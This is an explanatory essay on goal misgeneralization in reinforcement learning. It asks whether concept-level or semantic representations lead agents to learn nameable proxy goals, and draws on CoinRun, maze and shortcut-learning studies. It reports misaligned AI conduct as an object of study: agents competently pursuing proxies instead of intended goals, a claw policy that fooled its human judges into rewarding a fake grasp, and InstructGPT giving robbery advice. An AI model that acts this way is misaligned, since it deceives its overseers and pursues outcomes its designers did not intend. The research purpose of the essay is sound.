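# Why semantic representations make learned proxy objectives look like coherent goals

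## Learned proxies, goals and what an agent sees

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score, called the reward. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a frame of a video game, and takes an action. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Training covers a particular range of situations, called the training distribution. The policy still produces actions in situations outside that range, but training never scored its actions there.

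In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and then moved the coin elsewhere. The agents still ran and jumped competently, but they mostly ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

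Getting the coin is the intended goal, which is what the designers wanted the agent to pursue. Reaching the end of the level is a proxy, which was correlated with the intended goal in training and which the agent came to rely on or pursue instead. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new situation still acts capably but pursues a proxy, even though the training reward was correct. An agent that gets stuck at the first obstacle has a capability failure, because it no longer acts effectively.

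*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) showed that both failures can occur in one agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, and it trained alongside an expert bot that took the right route. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong route, the agent followed it skilfully past every obstacle and scored worse than if it had stood still, even though its observations included its reward. A wrong goal does more harm when the agent is competent, which is the practical reason for distinguishing the two failures.

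The border between failures of goals and failures of capability is not entirely settled. Langosco and colleagues require only that the behaviour look goal-directed and earn little reward. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that it could do the task after a little extra tuning. On their definition, an agent that cannot recognise a coin away from its usual wall may have a problem with perception rather than goals.

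### Why a correct reward is not enough

A reward function scores only what happens, so if the coin is at the end of every training level, a policy of getting the coin and a policy of going to the end receive the same reward. Shah and colleagues explain that which policy the network learns then depends on chance, such as the random starting values of its weights, and on inductive biases, the kinds of solution that its design and training method favour.

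Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization requires two conditions. First, training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over, because otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of moves. Second, some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. Most realistic tasks meet both conditions. The proxy has an advantage when it is easier to learn, either because it uses simpler features or because it is denser, meaning the agent gets feedback on it more often. One of their games rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which needed a key. After training in mazes where keys were scarce, the agent went out of its way to gather surplus keys in mazes where they were plentiful.

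The proxy need not match the goal perfectly to be learned, either. In a grid game that Shah and colleagues built, agents earned reward for apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained only on short episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone. The training data did distinguish the two goals, since apples earned reward and shields never did. But collecting shields reduced reward too little in training for the habit to disappear. Occasional levels on which proxy and goal disagree barely change the average reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization remains possible when training approximately maximises that average, but not when training minimises the worst-case regret, the largest shortfall from the best achievable result.

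A badly specified reward is a different fault from the CoinRun agent's. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a policy that was learning from human judgements to grab a ball with a claw. It learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp, and the judges rewarded it. This policy scored well because the reward was faulty, so the remedy is better judging. The CoinRun agent scores badly on a sound reward, and the remedy is to train it on levels with the coin in other places.

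It can be hard to tell whether a model has misgeneralized or was rewarded for the bad behavior in training. The language model InstructGPT, which its developers had trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. It may have seen mostly innocent questions in training and learned to be informative whatever the question, which would be misgeneralization. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, and may have rewarded answers like this one. Shah and colleagues don't decide between the two explanations.

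### Pixels and concepts

An agent can only learn proxies that its perception lets it distinguish. A colour image usually reaches a network as three grids of numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. A pixel-level feature is a pattern in those numbers, such as high values in the red grid, and need not match any human concept. A concept-level feature corresponds to something people have a word for, such as an object's kind, colour, shape or position.

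From the outside, a learned proxy is easy to mistake for a goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined maze agents that had learned to reach a yellow line. When offered a yellow gem or a red line, the agents mostly chose the gem. People see the gem as yellow, but on a screen yellow is red plus green, and the researchers traced this apparent preference for yellow largely to which colour channel each agent happened to use to find its target.

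The same difficulty arises when the goal is a kind of object. In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026) trained agents to find a named kind of object, such as a bed, in simulated houses, then replaced it with a different-looking object of the same kind. A standard agent, which had learned to see from reward alone, dropped from 94% success to 58%, while agents with a frozen, pretrained vision network kept at least 82%. The standard agent had learned to find one particular bed, for example, rather than beds in general. Even the best agent in the study did worse with new wall and floor surfaces, so concept-level perception is still a matter of degree.

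A semantic representation is an internal description of a scene from which later layers of the network can easily read concept-level features. A linear probe can make "easily" fairly exact. It is a simple classifier that scores each class by a weighted sum of the network's internal activations. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, treat a concept as a mapping from inputs to a fixed set of classes and use linear probes to look for it. If the probe predicts the class far better from the activations than from the raw input, the network has probably learned to represent the concept.

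Agents can acquire such representations in at least three ways, the first of which is training on reward alone. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, found 11 channels inside a maze agent that tracked the location of the cheese. Bush and colleagues found that an agent playing the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban encoded, for each square, whether it would later push a box off that square and in which direction. Their agent received the board as symbols, so the result is about planning concepts, not recognizing boxes in an image. *Understanding RL Vision*, an analysis of a CoinRun network, offers a hypothesis about when to expect such representations: the more diverse the training environments, the more interpretable the model.

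Designers can also give the agent a pretrained encoder, a network already trained on images, video or text, whose outputs the agent receives instead of pixels. The encoder may stay frozen or keep changing as the agent learns. Pretraining does not guarantee robust concepts. When Srivastava and colleagues changed surfaces, lighting and sky together, they found that for two of their three frozen encoders, a standard agent did no better than one that learned vision from scratch.

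The most direct way to give an agent a semantic representation is to use an object detector, software that finds the objects in a frame and gives the agent their kinds and positions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) warns that extracting too much information adds noise and encourages shortcuts, and that too much compression can discard details the task needs.

### Cues and goals

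An agent given a perfect list of objects can still attend to the wrong one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that, in tests on modified Atari games, object-based inputs made agents more robust mainly to visual changes and did not fully remove shortcuts. An agent can also attend to an object without pursuing it, as a driver might turn left at a church without wanting to go there. A cue is any feature the agent uses to choose actions, whether or not the agent pursues it. The wall at the end of a CoinRun level might be the agent's destination or only a landmark.

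*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a test for intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to produce the same outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would not light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he intended to get the money and did not intend to destroy the car. Means also count as intended. A coffee-fetching robot intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if they were already there.

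In CoinRun, the test is to put the coin right in front of the agent and see whether it changes course. The agent trained with coins only at the end does not, so getting the coin was not, on its own, a sufficient reason for what it did. Agents trained with coins in many places do change course. Ward and colleagues concede that a complete test would have to check every relevant combination of outcomes, which is infeasible. The same reasoning applies to the proxy. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it, which suggests that it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall.

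Psychologists make a related distinction between goal-directed actions, which typically change when their outcome loses value, and habits, which can persist. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers mistake goal-directed actions for habits when an experiment fails to devalue the outcome properly.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter standard, under which an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A thermostat fails this test because it would carry on as before if someone converted the heater into a cooler, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. Most trained policies fail for the same reason, since they adapted during training and their weights no longer change. A CoinRun agent that swerves towards a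 visible coin can therefore satisfy Ward's test and still fail Kenton's.

Whether an agent pursues a goal therefore depends on what "pursue" means. Shah and colleagues use a weak sense, in which behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing some task well, even if the agent has no inner representation of the goal. Ngo and colleagues use a stronger sense, in which a policy consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to favoured outcomes. Running to the end of a level shows at most that an agent pursues a goal in the weak sense.

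### The claim and its three tests

The claim at issue also comes from Ngo and colleagues, who consider policies trained first on broad data and then with reward. They expect that policies which generalise well beyond the tasks they were rewarded on will do so because they have learned robust high-level representations. The policies' goals would then probably be formulated in terms of those representations and also generalise coherently. Their main example is again InstructGPT, which learned to follow instructions in English and then followed them in French, as though it had learned to obey rather than learned a pattern in English text. Applied to proxies, the claim is that an agent which perceives objects and concepts will learn proxies that people can name and that behave like goals. The French example shows that a behaviour generalised, but it doesn't establish whether a goal did too.

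If the claim holds, concept-level proxies might be more stable than pixel-level ones, transfer more widely and be harder to detect. A proxy is stable to the extent that it survives new random seeds, perturbation and further training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents identically except for the random seed, and found that some ended up with different preferences. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to seek one object and then another, and found that the agents still valued the first object's features. These measures of stability can give different results, because a preference may depend on the seed and still persist through further training.

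Transfer is how far a proxy guides behaviour in situations unlike those in training. Measuring it requires a separating test, a situation in which the proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour, such as a CoinRun level with the coin halfway along. Brown and Young placed each agent in mazes with two objects, 276 pairings in all, some with a colour or shape absent from its training. They recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. Recording "neither" helps to distinguish a lack of ability from a preference. Whether all these choices fit one consistent ranking is a question of coherence, which has its own formal measures. Counts of choices also need a baseline, because an agent can reach an object by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time on their way to a visible target,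 so the researchers took an 80% choice rate as a full preference.

Detectability covers two separate tasks, and a concept-level proxy could make one harder and the other easier. One is noticing the proxy from behaviour. While the coin stays at the end of the level, the agent's behaviour doesn't reveal the proxy, and an investigator who moves the coin must already suspect that its position matters. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also cautions that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) add that the same behaviour can fit both narrow and broad goals. For example, a mouse in a maze might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness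 objectively. That may go too far, but a behavioural test rules out only those descriptions of the goal that predict something other than what the agent does in the test.

The other task is to detect the proxy inside the network. This is easier when the proxy has a name, because an investigator can train a probe for "coin" or "wall" but has no obvious label for an arbitrary pattern of pixels. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, so it can't distinguish a goal from a cue. Bush and colleagues therefore altered the plans they had decoded and checked that the agent's moves changed to match. Mini and colleagues redirected their maze agent by modifying a single activation.

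## The argument that concept-level features produce goal-like proxies

The argument for expecting nameable, goal-like proxies has five steps:

1. The training data fit many objectives equally well.
2. A learner favours features that predict reward and are easy to extract from its input.
3. A semantic representation makes concepts easy to extract.
4. The proxy that the agent learns is therefore likely to be a concept.
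5. A concept still applies when lighting, texture or place changes, so the agent behaves consistently and a short phrase describes what it does.

Ngo and colleagues expect policies to form goals from robust high-level representations, which is close to the argument's conclusion, though they do not set the argument out in this form. They define a policy's internally represented goals as the outcomes it plans towards, and are most interested in broad goals, which apply over long periods, across many tasks or in unprecedented situations. Their rule of thumb is that, all else equal, a policy learns the goals that correlate most consistently with reward. Acquiring resources is one candidate, because many real tasks require it and training could reinforce it even when every reward is correct.

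Another argument for concept-level goals appeals to simplicity. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions when several would fit, and a goal with fewer restrictions may be simpler to represent. "Follow instructions" has fewer restrictions than "follow instructions in English", which would explain why InstructGPT also followed instructions in French. But whether the broader goal is simpler depends on the representation. If a network represents a request the same way in both languages, it would have to learn "in English" as an extra condition. If it recognises requests only by their English words, the restriction adds nothing to learn, and the network would have to learn French to drop it. The simplicity argument therefore assumes a semantic representation and is not a separate reason to expect concept-level goals.

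### Several objectives fit the same data

The first step holds in CoinRun and in the grid game where agents kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. A 2022 forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, examines which goals might have fitted the training in that grid game. An agent that collected only apples would have died in training, and one that collected only shields would have earned nothing. But an agent could have done about equally well with any of three other goals: collecting both, collecting shields only while monsters exist, or collecting exactly five shields before turning to apples. The agent behaved as though it had learned to collect both, which is the simplest of the three.

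According to the post, agents might learn the simplest goal that works because a simple goal fixes fewer of the network's parameters. More settings of the network then implement that goal, so training is more likely to find one of them. For example, in a network with three parameters, fixing one leaves a surface of solutions, while fixing two leaves only a line. The post includes no experiments. Because parameters encode a policy rather than a goal, as a footnote acknowledges, the argument also depends on simple goals allowing simple policies. A commenter suggested that the order in which a network learns things may matter more.

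### Which features a learner favours

Most of the evidence for the second step comes from classifiers, which assign labels to inputs and take no actions. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right label in training, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input.

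To vary predictiveness and availability separately, they generated artificial data from two hidden features. The core feature alone gave the right label 90% of the time, and the shortcut feature was never more predictive. They made the shortcut more available by amplifying its signal in the input. They then compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of a statistically optimal classifier, because some reliance on a correlated feature is reasonable. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the amplified one. With enough amplification, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a stronger bias.

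For networks with two layers, Hermann and colleagues also derived how the properties trade off. Let *a* be a feature's amplification and *μ* the separation between the two classes on that feature, which increases with predictivity. A network with ReLU units, a common nonlinear component that outputs zero for any negative input, is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

*a*₁*μ*₁ > *a*₂*μ*₂.

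Doubling a feature's amplification therefore makes up for halving its class separation. A linear network has no such bias. The derivation assumes very wide networks and tightly clustered data and approximates the ReLU network with a polynomial, so the exact trade-off may not hold in practice.

The same preference appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each carried one of the features. The network relied more on the circle as it grew larger, and could rely on it more than the square even when the square was more predictive. In photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, the network relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Removing patches of the background or its colour made the network better at classifying birds against the wrong background. Ngo and colleagues'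 rule of thumb therefore often doesn't apply, because it requires all else to be equal, and a network can favour a highly available feature despite its weaker correlation with the label.

Whether an agent built on a pretrained model relies on a feature depends on how easy that feature is to extract after pretraining. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts from a puzzle about the language model BERT. After further training to judge whether one sentence follows from another, BERT treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two contain the same words. Yet other researchers could recover who did what to whom from BERT's internal representations with over 90% accuracy, so BERT used word overlap even though it had the relevant concept available.

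Lovering and colleagues attribute this to the word overlap being easier to extract. They measure extractability by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the correct labels as a classifier learns to detect the feature from successively larger blocks of data. A classifier that quickly becomes accurate needs few bits, so a short description length means the feature is easy to extract.

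The first experiment used sequences of ten numbers. In training, the number 2 tended to appear alongside the feature that determined the label, so the network could use it as a shortcut. When that feature was the presence of the number 1, which is about as easy to detect as a 2, the network learned the right rule even if only 0.1% of training examples contained a 2 without a 1. When the feature was that the first and last numbers matched, it was much harder to detect, with a description length about a thousand times that of the shortcut. The network then failed to learn the right rule even when a large share of the training examples contained a 2 without matching first and last numbers.

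Lovering and colleagues next fine-tuned language models on 20 grammar datasets, each pairing a correct rule with a spurious one. The easier the correct rule was to extract relative to the spurious one, the fewer counterexamples the models needed to learn it, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. When the correct rule was easier to extract, models learned it even though the spurious feature accompanied it in every training example. The researchers note that they have not shown extractability to be the cause, and suggest testing this by changing a feature's extractability before fine-tuning.

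Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, repeated the test with reward in place of labels. They rewarded GPT-2, a small language model, for writing a positive continuation of a film review when a target feature was present and a negative one when it was absent. In one task the target was a rating above 6 out of 10 at the start of the prompt, and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating. When the two always appeared together in training, models received higher reward on prompts that separated them if the target was relatively easy to extract. Harder targets needed more counterexamples, meaning prompts with only the spurious feature. The share needed in three tasks of increasing difficulty was 1%, 5% and 50%.

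This is the closest evidence that the second step applies to agents, but the agents were simple ones that responded to each prompt with a single piece of text and did not have to navigate. Cruz and colleagues also tested only one spurious feature at a time and discarded runs in which training had not produced a good policy.

### The price of a concept

More recent work turns the preference for easy features into a calculation. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a learner as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training data. Using a rule costs

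*L* + *N* × *D*

bits, where *L* is the length of the rule's own description, *N* is the number of training examples and *D* is the average number of extra bits per example that the rule's errors cost. A shortcut has a low *L* and a higher *D*, while a robust rule often has a higher *L* and a lower *D*. The learner should therefore switch from the shortcut to the robust rule when

*N* > (*L*<sub>robust</sub> − *L*<sub>shortcut</sub>) / (*D*<sub>shortcut</sub> − *D*<sub>robust</sub>).

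Suppose, using invented numbers, that the shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per example, while the robust rule takes 600 bits and wastes 0.1. The switch to the robust rule comes after 1,250 examples. If a pretrained encoder reduces the robust rule's description to 200 bits, it comes after 250. Marty and colleagues suggest pretraining has this effect but did not test it.

They did test the timing of the switch. Their networks classified handwritten digits as small or large from images in which the digit's colour and a watermark also carried information about the answer. Across their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

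According to the formula, more data does not help when two rules have equal *D* terms. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" have equal *D* terms in CoinRun's training levels, so the agent learns the simpler rule however many levels it plays. More data can also favour features that are hard to name. When the watermarks were more predictive than the digit's shape, networks with enough data switched from the shape to the watermarks, which were arbitrary patterns that they had to memorise.

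How easily a feature is learned depends on the learner. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, reviews several definitions of a simple feature, such as one that a small network can learn or one that a linear probe can decode before training, and finds no consensus. Paren also trained two types of network to find which bits of an input determined its label. Transformers, the type behind most language models, handled noisy labels better than plain multilayer networks but handled complex features worse. The networks also differed in size and training settings, so their design may not explain the whole difference. A claim that one goal is simpler than another therefore has to specify the network and the measure of simplicity.

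### A red square seen two ways

An invented example illustrates the last two steps. An agent sees a grey room with a red square on one side and a blue square on the other, and earns reward for reaching the red one. The red square's pixels have values of 220 for red, 30 for green and 30 for blue. Either of two rules would earn the agent full reward in training. Under the pixel rule, it heads for the side with more pixels whose red value is above 200, and stays put if there are none. Under the object rule, it heads for whatever object the encoder labels red.

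The table compares the two rules with the phrase "go to the red object" after four changes to the room. It assumes that the encoder recognises objects and colours as a person would, and that an orange-red square counts as red.

| Change to the room | "Go to the red object" | Pixel rule | Object rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim light halves every pixel value | Red square | Stays put | Red square |
| A large red wall stands on the blue square's side | Red square | Red wall | Red square |
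| An orange-red square (230, 80, 20) replaces the red one | Orange-red square | Orange-red square | Orange-red square |
| A red circle replaces the red square | Red circle | Red circle | Red circle |
| **Agreement with the phrase** | | **2 of 4** | **4 of 4** |

The pixel rule fails in two ways. In dim light the agent does nothing, which is a capability failure, and in the room with the red wall it competently reaches the wrong thing. An observer who saw only the second failure might conclude that the agent wants to be near as much red as possible, and would be surprised when it ignored a dimly lit square.

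These scores depend on the choice of tests. More rooms with red shapes in good light would bring the pixel rule's score closer to the object rule's, while a white wall, which also has a high red value, could make the pixel rule fail in another way. The scores also depend on the encoder. If it labels the orange-red square as orange, the object rule's score drops to three.

The designers, however, wanted the agent to reach a red square. By that standard, the object rule is right in three tests and the pixel rule in one. Both rules wrongly send the agent to the red circle. The object rule is easier to name, more consistent and closer to the intended goal, but it is still wrong. We would expect this error from Ngo and colleagues' simplicity argument, because "red object" has fewer restrictions than "red square".

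### Encoders retain more than concepts

The third step is true by the definition of a semantic representation, but whether real encoders make concepts easier to read than everything else is an empirical question. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 frozen encoders for information that people can barely see, such as how strongly software had compressed an image. With some encoders trained on images and captions, a linear classifier correctly identified an image's compression setting, out of six, more than 80% of the time, against 17% by chance.

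Such traces can interfere with recognition. An encoder represents images as points, and ideally images with similar content lie close together. Ramos and colleagues found that closeness also depended on how they were taken or processed. In one version of CLIP, a widely used encoder trained on captioned images, 70% of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same class of camera (smartphone or not). The figure was 53% for the least affected of the six encoders compared.

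Training on meaningful labels can itself produce these traces. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) point out that people photograph different things in different ways. Football pictures, for instance, tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, so focal length helps to predict the caption. To test whether networks exploit such correlations, the researchers recompressed a large set of labelled photographs so that each category tended to have its own compression setting. The stronger the link between category and setting, the more the network relied on compression. With strong links, it also became worse at recognising the objects in the original photographs. Altering colours, blurring images and converting some to greyscale during training greatly reduced this sensitivity.

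Neither study tested an agent, and the risk to agents depends on where their images come from. In a single simulator, every frame usually goes through the same processing, so compression doesn't correlate with reward. In recordings made in several laboratories, however, the camera could correlate with the task, and a robot that learns from them might learn a proxy that no one watching the video would think to name.

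Even when the encoder represents the relevant concepts, they may not be the easiest features to learn. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) developed a measure of availability for real photographs, based on how quickly a network would learn a given labelling. They inspected the mistakes of a pretrained ResNet-18 to find out which labelling it had learned in two tasks, recognising water birds and blond hair. In both tasks that labelling was more available than the correct one, so pretraining had not made the intended concept the easiest to learn.

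The fourth step also assumes that the agent settles on a concept its encoder already represents. Lovering and colleagues offer some support for this assumption, since they suspect that further training may fail to bring out a feature that is hard to extract after pretraining. But *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that further training can add a feature missing from the pretrained representation while preserving the existing ones. A proxy could therefore be a feature that the agent learned from the task.

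An agent can also combine concepts in ways that no short phrase describes. For example, a policy might score each object by its redness plus half its closeness to the left wall. Marty and colleagues found that real networks shifted gradually from one feature to another and could use both near the switching point. The fourth step therefore needs the additional assumption that one concept dominates.

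### The intended goal becomes easier too

An encoder that makes "red object" easy to extract may do the same for "red square". In Marty and colleagues' terms, it lowers *L* for both the proxy and the intended goal, and which one the model learns depends on the remaining difference in *L*. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that the final layers of an image network relied more on the intended features when the early layers had learned from data without the shortcut.

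Whether the proxy keeps its advantage depends on which features the encoder uses to represent the scene. If it represents colour and shape separately, "red object" requires one feature and "red square" requires two, so the proxy remains simpler. In CoinRun, an encoder with a single feature for coins might make "reach the coin" as simple as "reach the end of the level", or simpler. In the comparable case, Lovering and colleagues' models learned the correct rule even though it correlated perfectly with the spurious one. The five steps therefore predict what a proxy will look like if the agent learns one, and give a reason to expect fewer proxies when the intended goal is a simple concept.

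### A stable cue is not yet a goal

The fifth step moves from a concept that applies in many settings to behaviour that is consistent across them. Perception alone does not guarantee consistent behaviour. Suppose a barrier stands between the agent and the red square. An agent that always moves towards whatever looks red will push against the barrier, however well it recognises the square. To reach the square, it must either plan a route or have learned a more general skill for getting past obstacles.

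Ngo and colleagues illustrate planning with an agent called PlaNet, which learns three models. One infers the current state of the world from past observations, another predicts the next state from an action, and a third predicts the reward for each state. To choose an action, PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts the states each would lead to, and refines its plan towards the sequences with the highest predicted reward. If the reward model has learned a robust representation of some outcome, that outcome is one of the agent's goals.

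An agent of this kind could find its way round the barrier, but it could do so equally well if its reward model counted pixels with high red values. It would then cross the room to reach a red wall. Persistent, flexible behaviour therefore doesn't require a concept-level proxy, and such a proxy can also guide a simple reflex. The concept makes the target easier to name and to recognise in new conditions, while planning or learned control determines how persistently the agent pursues it.

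Better planning does not correct the target either. Ngo and colleagues point out that improving an agent's predictions about its actions should reduce capability failures. But if the agent's reward model is systematically biased, this can worsen goal misgeneralization, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong outcome.

Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how much networks without separate planning models plan internally. They cite agents in a simple car-racing game that learned to predict the results of their actions even though training rewarded only their driving. They also cite AlphaZero, a chess program that plans explicitly and learned human concepts such as king safety. Their argument does not require current networks to plan extensively. They expect planning to become more common because it makes good use of limited data and developers will increasingly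 build networks capable of it.

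## Agents trained from pixels and the names given to their proxies

Agents that learn to see from reward alone provide a comparison for the claim about semantic representations. They have no pretrained encoder or object detector, so if people can name their proxies too, a nameable proxy does not require semantic perception. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) gave the first explicit demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, which they then called an objective robustness failure, in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues is a later version of the same work with more experiments.

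The games came from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games in which software generates each level. Each agent saw one small colour image at a time and had no memory of earlier ones. Most agents trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, so they could not succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves.

### Moving right in CoinRun

Koch and colleagues suggest that CoinRun agents learned to go to the end of the level because doing so takes only a simple pattern of action, moving right repeatedly. This would explain how an agent without semantic perception can have a proxy that people can name. Moving right is already one of the agent's possible actions, so the agent does not have to learn a visual concept for it.

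To test how stable the proxy was, they trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. At 2%, agents missed the coin and ran to the end roughly a third as often as the original agents. Larger shares reduced this failure further. Cruz and colleagues found that features which are harder to extract need more counterexamples, and by that reasoning the coin was fairly easy to learn once the training levels required it.

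Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training method, a network with memory, and ten random seeds. Their agents also learned to reach the end of the level. Placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was again enough to prevent this, and the agents trained this way went on to collect coins anywhere.

A CoinRun agent can collect a misplaced coin by accident, because the coin is often in its path. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, the original agents earned almost the same reward as before. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, measured these accidents in another way. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a script that chose randomly among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%, so the agent's score is weak evidence of even a partial interest in coins. They attribute the small difference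 to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. An agent they later trained with an estimated reward for coins succeeded in 71.70% of levels.

The agent may not have represented the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask for help from a second agent trained on levels with moved coins. When the rule was to ask if uncertain about the next action, the first agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it came to the coin.

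Two controllers were trained on the test levels to decide when the helper should take over from the agent. The first received the game image and called the helper 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The second received only the activations in the agent's second-to-last layer. It called the helper less often with a coin present (6.1%) than without one (13.4%), and seemed to respond to ledges instead.

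Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal state does not capture the coin's existence. This claim is stronger than their evidence supports, because calling for help at ledges worked well and the second controller may not have needed information about coins. Earlier layers could also have contained that information. If they are right, though, the agent did not use the coin even as a cue, and it had no concept of a coin to pursue. A pretrained encoder might change this, since it could represent the coin whether or not the reward required it.

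### One network, two proxies

"Reach the end of the level" is still ambiguous, because it could mean moving right or being at the wall. At the end of an ordinary level, agents with either proxy behave the same way because the wall stops them. Langosco and colleagues separated the two proxies and found both in the same network.

The agents learned through proximal policy optimization, a common method that uses a network with two outputs, called the actor and the critic. The actor is the policy, which gives the probability of each action. The critic estimates how much reward the agent will go on to collect. Training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic had estimated. The actor and critic share the layers that process the image, but after training only the actor chooses the moves.

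To find out what raised the critic's estimate, the researchers first compared its output on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also calculated how strongly each pixel influenced the estimate, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. These pixel maps are hard to interpret, and on their own they would not have ruled out the possibility that the coin raised the estimate somewhat.

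The test with the permeable end wall showed that the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall. If the actor had shared the critic's proxy, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, it walked through and kept going right in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall and was lower on the other side.

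Neither error reduced the agent's reward in training. The agent could never get past the wall, so moving right always brought it to the coin, and being at the wall always meant being near the coin. But an agent that planned by searching for the states this critic rated most highly would presumably stay at the wall, even though it had learned from the same images and reward as the agent that walked through.

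A feature's name can mislead in a similar way. *Understanding RL Vision* analysed a CoinRun network in which one feature appeared to detect coins, and coins appeared to raise the critic's estimate. But in levels where the coins had been moved, that network also ran past them, and they generally no longer raised the estimate. The test levels came from a slightly different version of the game, which may explain part of the change. The feature may also have depended on the coin's usual surroundings, in which case "coin" was too broad a name for it.

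### Corners, cheese and keys

Koch and colleagues also trained an agent in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They again explain this by the simplicity of the action, but the explanation fits less well than in CoinRun, since the agent has to find a route through the maze to reach the corner.

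"Goes to the corner" is too simple a name for a closely related agent. Mini and colleagues studied a network trained with the cheese anywhere in the 5 × 5 squares nearest the corner. They tested it in 5,239 mazes where the cheese was outside that area and the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, and in some it went to neither the cheese nor the corner.

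Mini and colleagues could predict the agent's choices with 82.4% accuracy from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. The nearer the cheese, the more likely the agent was to go for it. The straight-line distance from the fork seemed to matter even after they allowed for the number of steps, though they were less confident about this factor. An agent that wanted to reach cheese quickly would consider only the steps, so the sight of cheese nearby may have triggered the pursuit.

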